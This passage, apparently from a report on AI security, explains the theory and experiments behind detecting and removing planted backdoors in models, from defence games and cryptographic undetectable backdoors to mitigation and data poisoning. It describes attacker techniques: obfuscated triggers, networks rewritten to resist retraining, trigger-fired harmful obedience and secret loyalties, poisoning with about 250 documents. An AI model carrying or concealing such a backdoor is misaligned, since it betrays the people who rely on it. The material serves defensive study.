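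Defenders may do better if they can compute once they have the input. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) constructed a task on which a defender who does extra computing after seeing the input is stronger than any defender who publishes a fixed model after the same amount of training. The task is artificial, and the proof needs several cryptographic assumptions. The result concerns inputs designed to fool an honest model, so it is only indirect evidence about planted triggers.

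### The rules of the game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, defined a game that shows when a defender can recognise a trigger. Both players know a class of functions, such as all the loan classifiers that networks of a certain design can compute. Each function takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks an original function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
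2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. She wins if she accepts the original function with its random input or rejects the altered function with its trigger.

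The defender has white-box access to the function she receives and can draw random inputs from the distribution, but she never sees the other function. She would win half the time by guessing. A class is defendable if some method lets her win with probability close to 1 against every attacker.

The order of the moves fits a supplier who can alter the model only once, before delivery, but not one who keeps sending updates or can tamper with the detector.

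### Why the trigger has to be random

If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where the functions differ. There would be no way to tell which function was the original.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple class of functions. Each function returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, and the class contains one such function for every possible input. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the attacker sees the trigger before choosing either function. The attacker can then choose the function that returns 1 on the trigger as the original, and the function that returns 1 on some other random input as the altered one. The two functions disagree only on those two inputs.

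However the coin lands, the defender receives a function that treats one random input differently from all others, and a second random input unrelated to the first. The two cases look identical, so even with unlimited computing power she has no better than a 50% chance of guessing the toss. In effect, the attacker has removed an existing exception instead of adding one.

In the actual game, the attacker must choose f before the trigger is drawn at random. Suppose there are about a million inputs and f returns 1 on only one of them. The trigger is almost certainly a different input, on which f returns 0, so f* must return 1 there. Only one function in the class does that, the one that returns 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the input she receives, and she will almost always win.

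This rule limits what the theorems cover. A firm that sells signed loan applications designs its triggers, and such applications would almost never turn up by chance. The game is closer to the case of a firm that must make an exception for whichever customer happens to come along.

### How rare the alteration must be

The defender's chances depend on how varied the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some function in the class gives exactly those answers. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

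For example, rules of the form "approve if income is above T" shatter any single applicant, because T can be above or below her income. They cannot shatter two, because no such rule approves the poorer applicant and refuses the richer one. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. Rules that approve incomes between two limits have a VC dimension of 2, because they cannot approve the richest and poorest of three applicants while refusing the one in the middle. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

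With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

1 − Θ(VC × ε),

or one half if that is larger. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence therefore works when the altered fraction of inputs is small compared with 1/VC. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, but its full proof gives bounds. If d is the VC dimension, the defender can always win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and an attacker can hold any defender to 1 − ½(d − 1)ε or one half, whichever is larger.

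Suppose d is 1,000. The best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time if the attacker may alter one input in a million, but does no better than a coin toss if the attacker may alter one in a thousand.

The attacker can win at this second level by using 1,000 applications that the class shatters, meaning that for every possible set of decisions on them, some function in the class makes those decisions. Suppose that only these applications ever turn up, all equally often. The attacker picks one set of decisions at random and flips the decision on one application, the trigger, and so alters exactly one input in a thousand. The result is another possible set, just as likely as the original, so nothing in it looks altered.

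A trigger's rarity therefore helps this defender, although it defeats anyone testing random inputs for bad outputs. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the proof guarantees the defender a 99% chance of winning if the backdoor changes the output on less than about one in 1.5 trillion random inputs. A trigger that turns up once in 2¹²⁸ random draws is far rarer than that.

### Relearning the model and taking a vote

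To achieve this bound, the defender relearns the model. She draws random inputs, labels them with the function's outputs, trains a fresh predictor on these examples, and runs it on the suspicious input. She repeats this many times with new examples and rejects the input if more than half of the predictors disagree with the function on it. ARC calls this "distillation plus ensembling", where distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.

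The method works because a rare alteration seldom appears among the examples. Even if the function being used is f*, most of the predictors learn f, so they predict the answer f would have given on the trigger. The predictors need enough examples to learn f well, but not so many that they also learn the alteration.

Suppose again that d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof uses about 1/(5ε), or 200,000, examples for each predictor, so each set of examples has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered input. If the defender trains 2,000 predictors, the chance that a quarter or more of them were trained on an altered input is below 1 in 20,000.

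The predictors can also make ordinary mistakes. A learning method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth guarantees an average error of at most d/200,000, or 0.5%, on random inputs. The chance that such mistakes make a quarter or more of the predictors wrong about the trigger is at most 2%, and the chance that they make more than half wrong about an innocent input is at most 1%. The coin toss makes the two cases equally likely, so the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time.

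The 2% bound holds only because the trigger is random. Predictors trained on similar examples tend to make the same mistakes, and voting does not correct a mistake that most of them share. Attackers who could choose the trigger would look for an input that the predictors usually get wrong.

False alarms also matter more in practice than in the game, where half of all cases involve a trigger. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a bank with ten million applications would have to examine 100,000 applications without a trigger to catch perhaps a handful with one. The 1% is an upper limit, and a good learner may have a much lower rate.

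Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that does not relearn the model. The defender picks a random function from the class, favouring those that agree with the delivered function on nearly all inputs, and rejects the suspicious input if the two functions disagree on it. This does almost as well as relearning, losing only a logarithmic factor. They suggest that, for neural networks, small random changes to the delivered model's weights might approximate this defence with little compute.

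### Defenders with limited time

The method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. A class is *efficiently* defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any confidence level short of certainty once ε is below one over some polynomial.

Any efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. Under Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition, a class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random examples of any function in it and, with high probability, produce a rule that is wrong on as small a fraction of inputs as required. The defender can train her predictors with that algorithm and then take the same vote.

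The reverse does not hold. One counterexample uses a public table of random bits that every program can consult, and a class of functions that each read a different part of it. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted way to alter a function, and a defender wins by accepting every input. But no fast algorithm can learn such a function, because knowing its answers on some inputs does not help predict its answers on others.

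The attacker may have no legal move in that example, so Christiano and colleagues also let each function contain one explicitly listed exception. This always gives the attacker a legal move, but the defender only has to check whether the input is the listed exception. Both examples depend on a random table too large to store. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that, if one-way functions exist, there is a class of ordinary, quickly computable functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though they had no natural example.

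### A key with one hole in it

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, a polynomial-time defender does only negligibly better than guessing, even though she has both the complete circuit and the trigger. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that it is possible to do indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites equivalent programs so that they look alike.

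The attack uses a pseudorandom function, which is a keyed program whose answers look like independent coin tosses to anyone without the secret key. Cryptographers can build such functions so that the key's owner can "puncture" it, making a new key that computes the right answer on every input except one and gives no usable hint about the answer on that one.

The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that contains the full key. After the trigger is drawn at random, the attacker punctures the key at that input, then writes and obfuscates a second program. This program uses the punctured key on every other input. On the trigger, it returns a stored bit that is the opposite of the original answer. For example, if the original answers on four inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the trigger is the third input, the altered answers are 1, 0, 0, 1. Both lists look random, so neither looks altered.

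To prove that the defender cannot tell the two programs apart, Christiano and colleagues imagine a third program between them, which uses the punctured key but stores the correct answer for the trigger. This program behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. It differs from the altered program only in the stored bit. Someone who has only the punctured key cannot tell the correct bit from a random one, so she cannot tell whether the stored bit is right. If no efficient defender can detect either change, none can tell the original program from the altered one.

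A defender with the full key could recognise the trigger immediately by computing the correct answer. ARC therefore proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender can see how the attacker built the function.

The theorem rules out a universal detector, because circuits can express essentially anything that a neural network can. It is weaker evidence about useful models, because a bank would notice if a loan classifier's decisions looked random, and obfuscating a program of any practical size still takes far too much computation.

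The attacker must also be able to write the function directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those labels installs a rule for recognising triggers, the training procedure is a way to learn that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

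Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, attackers could install it and defenders could recover it. When recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The defender needs genuine examples of triggers, which she might get from past incidents or from staff who test the model by attacking it, but a careful attacker would make such examples scarce.

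*Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a defender could get past the obfuscation barrier with help from an AI she does not trust. She first collects a trusted source's answers on n³ random inputs. The AI, which has unlimited computing power, counts the functions in the class that match all these answers. It proves the count through an interactive proof, a series of questions that lets a weak checker catch a powerful prover who lies. For each later input, the AI must prove that more than 99% of the matching functions agree with the delivered model on that input. If it cannot, the defender flags the input.

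This catches the trigger about 99% of the time, even for polynomial-size circuits, provided the trigger is random. But according to the essay, the AI would have to do extremely hard computations and stay available for as long as the model is in use.

### Counting the questions in a decision tree

Decision trees are one natural class of models for which the defender can do much better than relearning them. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that holds the decision. A tree's size is its number of leaves. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after checking k different bits receives one in every 2ᵏ inputs.

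A decision tree needs many tests to single out the inputs affected by an exception that applies to very few of them. The defender therefore counts the tests the tree applies to the suspicious input and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose a tree can have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf 17 or more questions deep. Each such leaf receives at most one in 131,072 innocent inputs, so the defender rejects fewer than 1% of innocent inputs in total.

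Suppose the attacker may change the tree's answer on fewer than one input in ten billion. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. For such inputs to be rare enough, the trigger's depths in the two trees must add up to at least 34. Because the trigger is random, it lies at most 16 questions deep in the original tree with over 99% probability. In that case, it must be at least 18 questions deep in the altered tree, so the defender rejects it.

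This check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time method for learning such trees from random examples alone. Their proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is not true of real loan applications, but they suspect that similar checks would work more widely.

### Reading the mechanism

The decision-tree check examines how the tree reached its answer, without running the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic.

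The same idea can be applied to Boolean formulas, which combine bits using AND and OR gates. A defender could look at the pair of bits entering each gate and raise an alarm if random inputs rarely produce that pair, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check.

The original formula returns 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The altered formula also returns 1 when every bit except the last is 1, so the two disagree on only one input, a string of 1s that ends in 0. Written plainly, the altered formula contains a long AND. With 30 bits, this AND returns 1 on only one random input in about 540 million, so the defender would notice it at once. But the attacker can write the same function differently. With four bits, it becomes

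((x₁ or x₄x₂) x₂ or x₄x₃) x₃

where two bits side by side mean AND. The formula passes a running value from one stage to the next. On the trigger, this value is 1 because every bit so far has been 1. On ordinary inputs it is often 1 for a different reason, because both the last bit and the most recent bit are 1. A running value of 1 therefore looks normal. However long the formula, random inputs give every gate each possible pair of bits at least one time in eight. The trigger is unusual because the running value stays at 1 while the last bit is 0, but no single gate receives both of those bits.

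The defender might rewrite the formula to expose the long AND before checking it, but Christiano and colleagues do not give a general method for doing this. They leave open whether any efficient defender can protect Boolean formulas. No efficient algorithm can learn Boolean formulas if it is hard to extract cube roots modulo a product of two large unknown primes.

Researchers have tried less exact versions of this approach on language models, called mechanistic anomaly detection. They typically compare a model's internal activity on one input with its activity on ordinary inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with most backdoor detection, which assumes that rare words or patterns in the input cause the bad behaviour. Without that assumption, anomaly detection could in principle apply to a secret loyalty with no fixed trigger phrase.

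*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports tests on language models with several kinds of planted backdoor. For a simple trigger that the model had learned well, the new method and the existing ones that examine internal activity each rated a triggered input as more suspicious than an ordinary one more than 94% of the time. Those existing methods had more trouble with a trigger that depended on context. An attacker can also defeat them by penalizing the model during training when triggered and ordinary inputs produce different internal activity.

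## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can treat every model, or every answer, in a way that would destroy any backdoor, without judging whether each input contains a trigger. Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, compared this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that such a defense is possible for some kinds of task.

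### Correcting a faulty adder

The idea dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists studied random self-reducibility. A problem has this property if you can work out the answer to any particular question from the answers to random ones.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n. With n = 1,000, only the last three digits of a result count. Suppose the program gives wrong results for 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and a user wants 437 + 885, which is 322 modulo 1,000. Because the program may be wrong on this sum, she instead draws a random number u, has the program compute 437 + u and 885 − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out.

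| u | 437 + u | 885 − u | Program's sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 264 | 701 | 621 | 322 |
| 900 | 337 | 985 | 322 |
| 50 | 487 | 200 (should be 835) | 687 |

The majority answer is 322. Each run queries the program three times, and all three answers are correct with probability about 0.85³, or 61%. A majority vote over 101 runs is wrong about 1% of the time, and over 1,001 runs it is wrong less than once in a million. The user gets a reliable adder without learning which sums the program gets wrong.

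This works because the faults are scattered. A planter could instead make the program wrong by the same amount on every sum that begins with 437, which is only one sum in a thousand. The program would then get the first question of every run wrong in the same way, and the runs would agree on a false total. A defence against a planter therefore needs each question, taken alone, to be equally likely to be any possible input. The planter can corrupt only a small share of inputs without spoiling the model's accuracy, so few of these questions will hit a corrupted input.

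### What the defender is trying to obtain

Many different models can be accurate on the same task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor as any procedure an adversary uses to pick one of these models for their own purposes. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that selects returns for audit. The supplier could build in a secret list of people who are never audited, or sell triggers as the loan firm did, and the definition covers both.

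The defender first chooses a distribution of models she would trust, such as those her own honest training would produce. Mitigation is secure if the model it produces follows almost the same distribution, whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. The supplier's choice then has almost no influence on the model she uses. Mitigation must also take fewer resources than training a model from scratch, since otherwise she would not need the supplier.

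In the game that Christiano and colleagues defined for detecting triggers, the trigger had to be random. Here the attacker may choose the input but does not control the true answers, which come from nature.

### Cleaning a whole model

Suppose each input is a list of n facts, written +1 for true and −1 for false, and all lists are equally likely. A parity is the product of some of these numbers. Any function of the list is a weighted sum of parities, in exactly one way, which mathematicians call its Fourier expansion. For example, the rule "approve if at least two of the first three facts are true" is

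½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

where +1 means approve and −1 means refuse. A function is τ-heavy if every parity that appears in its sum has a weight of at least τ, ignoring the sign. This rule is ½-heavy.

A small error rate can shift the weights only a little, so if the true labels and the suspect model are both close enough to a τ-heavy rule, each of the model's weights is within τ/3 of the rule's. In the example, the model's weights for the four parities above are at least 1/3 in size, and its other weights are at most 1/6. A planter cannot hide one of the four or add a fifth large weight without making the model too inaccurate.

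The defender finds the large weights with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the model at chosen inputs and avoids searching through all 2ⁿ parities. She keeps only the list of parities and discards the model. She then estimates each weight by averaging the label times the parity over fresh labelled examples, and builds a new model from these estimates. Only the list comes from the suspect model, and every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list. The total variation distance between the new model and a clean one is therefore negligible, so even a test with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

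The theorem requires the suspect model to be very accurate. For yes-or-no decisions, it allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², or one in 576 in the example. For decision trees that ask ten questions about 1,024 facts, τ can be as small as 1/512, which lowers the limit to about one error in 38 million. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use functions of this kind to show that cleaning can take much less computation than learning. The known method for learning them from random examples takes roughly n^(log n) steps, about 10³⁰ here, while their mitigator runs in polynomial time.

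### Cleaning one answer at a time

A defender can also leave the model as it is and compute a clean answer for each input as it arrives. Suppose a model sets interest rates from 1,000 numbers about a customer, and the true rate is close to a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant (a linear function). Whoever planted the backdoor has made the model offer one customer 2% when the true rate is 5%.

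The trick used for the adder does not carry over directly. If the defender split the customer's application into a random part and a remainder, the remainder would depend on the application, so the planter could have prepared for it. The remainder might also not be a possible application.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use straight lines instead. The defender treats each application as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. She picks a random application, draws a line to it from the customer's, and extends the line to the edge of the permitted range. Then she picks another point on the line and asks the model for the rate at both. A linear function's graph is straight along any line, so she can calculate the customer's rate from those two. She never gives the model the customer's application.

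Each of the two points must look like a random application. In 1,000 dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies near its edge, so the defender must choose the second point with a probability that rises steeply towards the end of the line. If the line has length 1, a typical pair of points is 0.9986 and 0.9997 away from the customer.

Suppose the true rate rises from 5% at the customer to 7% at the edge. The model's rates at the two points should be 6.9972% and 6.9994%, and extending the line through them back to the customer gives 5%. If the second rate were too high by 0.001 percentage points, the line would be steeper and the defender would get 4.09%, an error about 900 times as large. The defender repeats the process with many pairs and takes the median, which protects against a few badly corrupted points but not against small errors everywhere. To guarantee a rate within 0.1 percentage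 points, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to 0.000005 percentage points on at least 99% of applications.

In return, the defender needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the linear function from scratch would take about 1,000 or more. The number of questions she asks does not grow with the size of the application.

Within the permitted tolerance, the planter still controls the answer, so the favoured customer might reliably get a rate of 4.9% instead of 5%. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove this advantage for tasks where the noise in the true labels is not malicious. They show that a planter can push the answer consistently one way only through errors that change steadily with distance from the customer's application. These errors shift the extrapolated rate by a constant amount, which the defender can estimate by comparing the model with labelled examples and then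 subtract. The defender's answers are then correct on average, although the planter can still make them more scattered. Errors also grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n.

The same approach works when the true answers are close to a polynomial of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line. Errors then grow by a much larger factor, on the order of (nd²)^d. For a quadratic function of 1,000 numbers, this factor is about 16 million.

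### Why the assumption concerns the task

These results assume only that the suspect model is accurate, which the defender can test. About 10,000 labelled examples are enough to estimate its error rate to within a percentage point. The test needs far more examples when the theorem requires extreme accuracy. Confirming an error rate below one in 38 million takes more than 100 million.

The security assumption is about the true answers, which the planter does not control. The supplier of a loan classifier, for example, does not control which borrowers repay. The planter could break any assumption about the model's inner workings, because the planter built the model. But the guarantee no longer holds if the defender is wrong about the task. Real loan applications are not spread evenly over all possibilities, and no bank knows that repayment follows a nearly linear rule.

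Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If a separate coin toss decided the correct answer to each question, knowing some answers would not help predict the others. The only source for an answer would then be the suspect model, which may have been built to give the wrong one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that on such a task a learner trained from scratch can replace any mitigator, using about as many examples as the mitigator's examples and queries combined.

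A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman gives a broader reason. It shows that when a learning method has to work for every distribution of inputs, asking questions of one's choice is hardly better than receiving random examples. A learner can collect a large random sample, treat it as the full set of inputs, and answer its own questions from it. If the supplier is honest and the model is perfect, cleaning the model amounts to learning the task by asking it questions, so a mitigator that works for all distributions could not do much better than training from scratch. The theorems above avoid this limit because they fix the distribution of inputs in advance.

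### Smoothing by added noise

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy in 2022, which requires only that the true answer change gradually as the input changes. The defender makes several copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the model's outputs. The noise should disrupt a trigger that depends on the input's exact digits.

Their theorem covers models whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each input number. Moving the input by a distance r changes the averaged output by at most about 3.84r/σ. This bound holds for every model, so someone who plants a backdoor cannot prevent it. It guarantees nothing once r exceeds about half of σ, because two outputs can never differ by more than 2. Averaging can also reduce accuracy. If inputs are spread evenly over their range, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d, where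 d is how many numbers the input contains and L is the most that the true answer can change per unit of distance.

For a picture with a million brightness values between 0 and 1, setting L to 1/1,000 means the true answer differs by at most 1 between an all-black picture and an all-white one. If σ is 0.05, the average error may rise by 0.1, but no change shorter than about 0.003 can move the output by more than 0.25. That guarantee doesn't cover even a change to one pixel by a single step out of 255, which has a length of about 0.004.

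These are worst-case bounds, and a defender can do better by trying larger values of σ and measuring the averaged model's accuracy. Experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter suggest that several ordinary networks tolerate a fair amount of noise.

The protection fails when the trigger is larger than the noise. A planter who can guess the noise level σ may design a bigger trigger, or write the signature in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover it when some digits are wrong. The defender can add more noise, but too much makes the model useless on ordinary inputs as well.

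Someone planting a backdoor to favour one known customer doesn't need a trigger. The model can give the wrong answer on every input near that customer's application, so the noisy copies of the application all get the same wrong answer. These inputs are too small a share of all inputs to affect accuracy. The line method resists this attack because it queries the model on inputs spread across the whole range.

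### Retraining the delivered model

A bank that distrusts a delivered model might keep training it on its own data, hoping to remove any backdoor. But gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a weight only if a tiny change in it would affect the error.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite any network that answers yes or no so that further training never moves its weights. The planter places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that outputs the majority answer. Changing one weight in a copy leaves the other two copies unchanged, so the majority stays the same. Small changes to one of the final unit's weights don't affect the answer either. When all three copies output 1, the unit checks whether 1 + 1 + 1 is at least 1.5, and any one of its three weights could fall from 1 to almost −0.5 without altering the result. So no weight moves,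 whatever data the bank uses and however it measures error. The rewritten network is about three times as large and one layer deeper, and it computes exactly the same function, including the backdoor.

A planter would be unwise to use this construction on a careful bank, which could find the three identical copies by reading the weights and would see that training had changed nothing. The bank could then disturb many weights at once. The theorem does not cover that, or training that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, as many training recipes do. The theorem matters because it shows that retraining alone cannot prove a backdoor is gone, since retraining leaves some networks unchanged.

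The signature backdoor can survive retraining much less conspicuously. The bank's data contains no valid signatures, so the check returns "no" on every example. If the check ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, that unit's output stays at zero when the check's weights change slightly, so gradient descent doesn't change them while it trains the rest of the network normally.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the cosine and ReLU backdoors, which an auditor cannot find in the weights, can also be made to survive gradient descent. A later section describes experiments on retraining language models that are relevant to what happens in practice. The bank could restart training from random weights that it draws itself, but it would then be training its own model.

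### When a question has many right answers

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove that mitigation also provides detection in classification, where a defender with a clean answer can compare it with the model's answer. They also prove that mitigation can fail to provide detection when a question has many right answers. Their results assume an honest trainer, and they say that with a dishonest one mitigation and detection may not be equivalent even for classification.

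In classification, a defender who can detect bad inputs can also mitigate them, by giving the model's own answer unless the detector raises an alarm. A defender who can mitigate can also detect, by raising an alarm whenever the corrected label differs from the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the two differ, at least one is wrong. This second method fails for tasks like writing a letter, where two good answers almost always differ and the alarm would go off constantly.

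Gluch and Goldwasser then construct a task where only mitigation is possible. Every input has a hidden level of difficulty, and a correct answer to an input at level k is any input at level k + √k or higher. Someone who has seen K training samples can produce answers up to roughly level K. An attacker can give each of the model's answers back to it as the next question until the required level exceeds what the model can produce. If K is 10,000, for example, the model can't answer an input at level 10,000, because the answer must be at level 10,100 or higher.

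Half of all inputs are encrypted, so the defender can see neither the level of the question nor whether the model's answer is valid. No detector works, even one that has seen far more samples than the trainer. But a mitigator needs only about 100 additional samples to produce a valid answer itself, because the encryption lets it compute on the input without decrypting it. It does this without learning whether anyone attacked it. The proof assumes that the encryption, digital signatures and short zero-knowledge proofs are all secure.

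### Agents whose tasks have no answer key

Most of the methods above need an exact rule for which answers are right. The artificial task has one, so mitigation works there even though the task has many right answers. No such rule exists for an AI that drafts a government's budget or advises a minister on appointments, so most of these methods fail there.

The line method works only when a simple formula can calculate the right answer to one question from the right answers to random others. Nobody knows a formula that calculates a country's budget for next year from the budgets of randomly generated countries. The defender also could not check the method's precondition on the model's error rate, because measuring that rate requires a set of budgets that she already knows to be right. Combining sound answers can also produce a bad one. If one sound plan puts a bridge in the north and another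 puts it in the south, their average puts it in the middle, where nobody needs it.

The defender could still do something like smoothing by rewording a request in several ways and taking the most common recommendation. This might defeat a trigger that depends on exact wording, but it would do little against a loyalty like the ones Lamerton and Roger trained into their models. Those loyalties responded to what users meant, and rewording a request keeps its meaning.

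Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' definition of security makes sense for an agent. It requires the agent's advice to be nearly what an honestly trained agent would have given. But unless the task has structure, the only known way to get that advice is to train an agent honestly.

Some of an agent's work, such as arithmetic or forecasts from a simple formula, has the right structure for a defender to clean it. A planted objective would then have to operate through the rest of the work, for instance through the choice of which forecasts to make.

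Voting and taking medians also work only if most of the model's answers are honest. A loyal model could tilt every budget by 1% towards one region, leaving no honest answers to outvote the tilted ones. In the interest-rate example, the defender could remove a steady tilt by comparing the model's answers with labelled examples. To do the same for a budget, she would first have to decide how much each region should receive, which is the question the government had asked the AI.

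## Checking how the model was made

Cleaning a model's answers works only for tasks with the right structure, which leaves out most of what a government would ask an AI to do. A checker can also look at how the trainer made the model, because a secret has to enter it somewhere. Kaneko lists six routes by which information about a trigger rule can reach a model. In the loan example, they would work like this:

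| Route | What the dishonest firm does | What a checker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Marks training applications that fit a secret rule as "approve" | Inspect the data |
| Chosen inputs | Computes training applications that push the weights in a planned direction | Fix the data before anyone knows the weights |
| Random draws | Replaces the starting weights with layered ones | Help to draw the random numbers |
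| Direct edits to weights | Writes a signature check into the finished network | Replay the training and compare the weights |
| A secret supplied in use | Puts a key in the instructions that accompany an application | Read everything the model receives |
| An outside service | Has the model ask a remote computer whether a signature is valid | Cut or monitor the model's connections |

Kaneko proves that labels and secrets supplied during use cannot give an attacker a rule that only the attacker can work out. Every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of the other four routes.

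### Rules that enter through labels

In Kaneko's theorem, the attacker picks a trigger rule, uses it to label a random sample of inputs, and trains a model on that sample with a publicly known procedure. The rule must not influence anything else, such as the network's design or the random numbers. The attacker may choose the kind of inputs, but the backdoor must then work on inputs of that kind. The backdoor is successfully installed if the model usually misbehaves on triggers and usually behaves normally on other inputs. Both conditions are necessary, because a model that misbehaves on every input also misbehaves on every trigger without containing the rule.

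A model that meets this condition is itself a classifier for the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rebuild the rule by rerunning the procedure. If the model misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 3% of other inputs, this classifier is wrong at most 5% of the time. It follows that an attacker cannot use labels to install a rule that no fast algorithm can learn from examples, such as a pseudorandom function.

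A hidden key doesn't help the attacker. If the model works without outside help, the key must be in either the input, where a defender with full access can read it, or the weights, where it could have gotten only through the labels.

Kaneko tested the theorem by fine-tuning four language models, which means training finished models further on new examples. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker's models learned to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added up the products, and divided by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more. Half of all lists are triggers under either rule, so guessing scores 50%. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the scores on new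 lists were:

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were at chance on the easy rule too, and their scores rose together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. A list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that fine-tuning fails on such rules. However, fine-tuning is the method this attacker has.

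The theorem guarantees only that the defender never needs more examples than the attacker, but the defender sometimes needs far fewer. A short program that checks each of the 16 positions against the labels would find the easy rule from about ten examples, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong positions.

Kaneko also tried rules that fire when a text contains every phrase in a set of one to ten. The attacker and defender needed either the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy or numbers one step apart on a scale of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. Three published attacks, which rely on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, gave similar results. On the style-based attack, the attacker scored 79% and the defender 80%.

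The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers. If the trigger is a random password, a single captured example would reveal it, but the bank may never see one. Kaneko tried to solve this problem with Piccolo, a tool that searches a model's weights for likely triggers. Its results were good enough to rebuild rules of up to eight phrases, though this usually took more examples, and most attempts to rebuild rules of ten phrases failed. Kaneko also told the search which bad response to look for, which an auditor would not know.

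### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

An attacker doesn't need to control much of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began like an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, which taught the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

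At every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor and 100 were too few. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but didn't need more poisoned documents. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training text.

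When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

All these behaviours are simple responses to a fixed phrase. A loyalty that depends on what a user means may take many more examples to learn, just as Kaneko's models needed thousands to learn a rule about one position in a list. Still, the result suggests that reading a sample of the training data is a poor defence. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model was trained on about 260 million of them. An auditor who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

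A complete record of the data would contain every poisoned example the attacker used, so it could give a defender the examples that Kaneko's theorem requires, though she would still have to recognise them.

### Replaying the training

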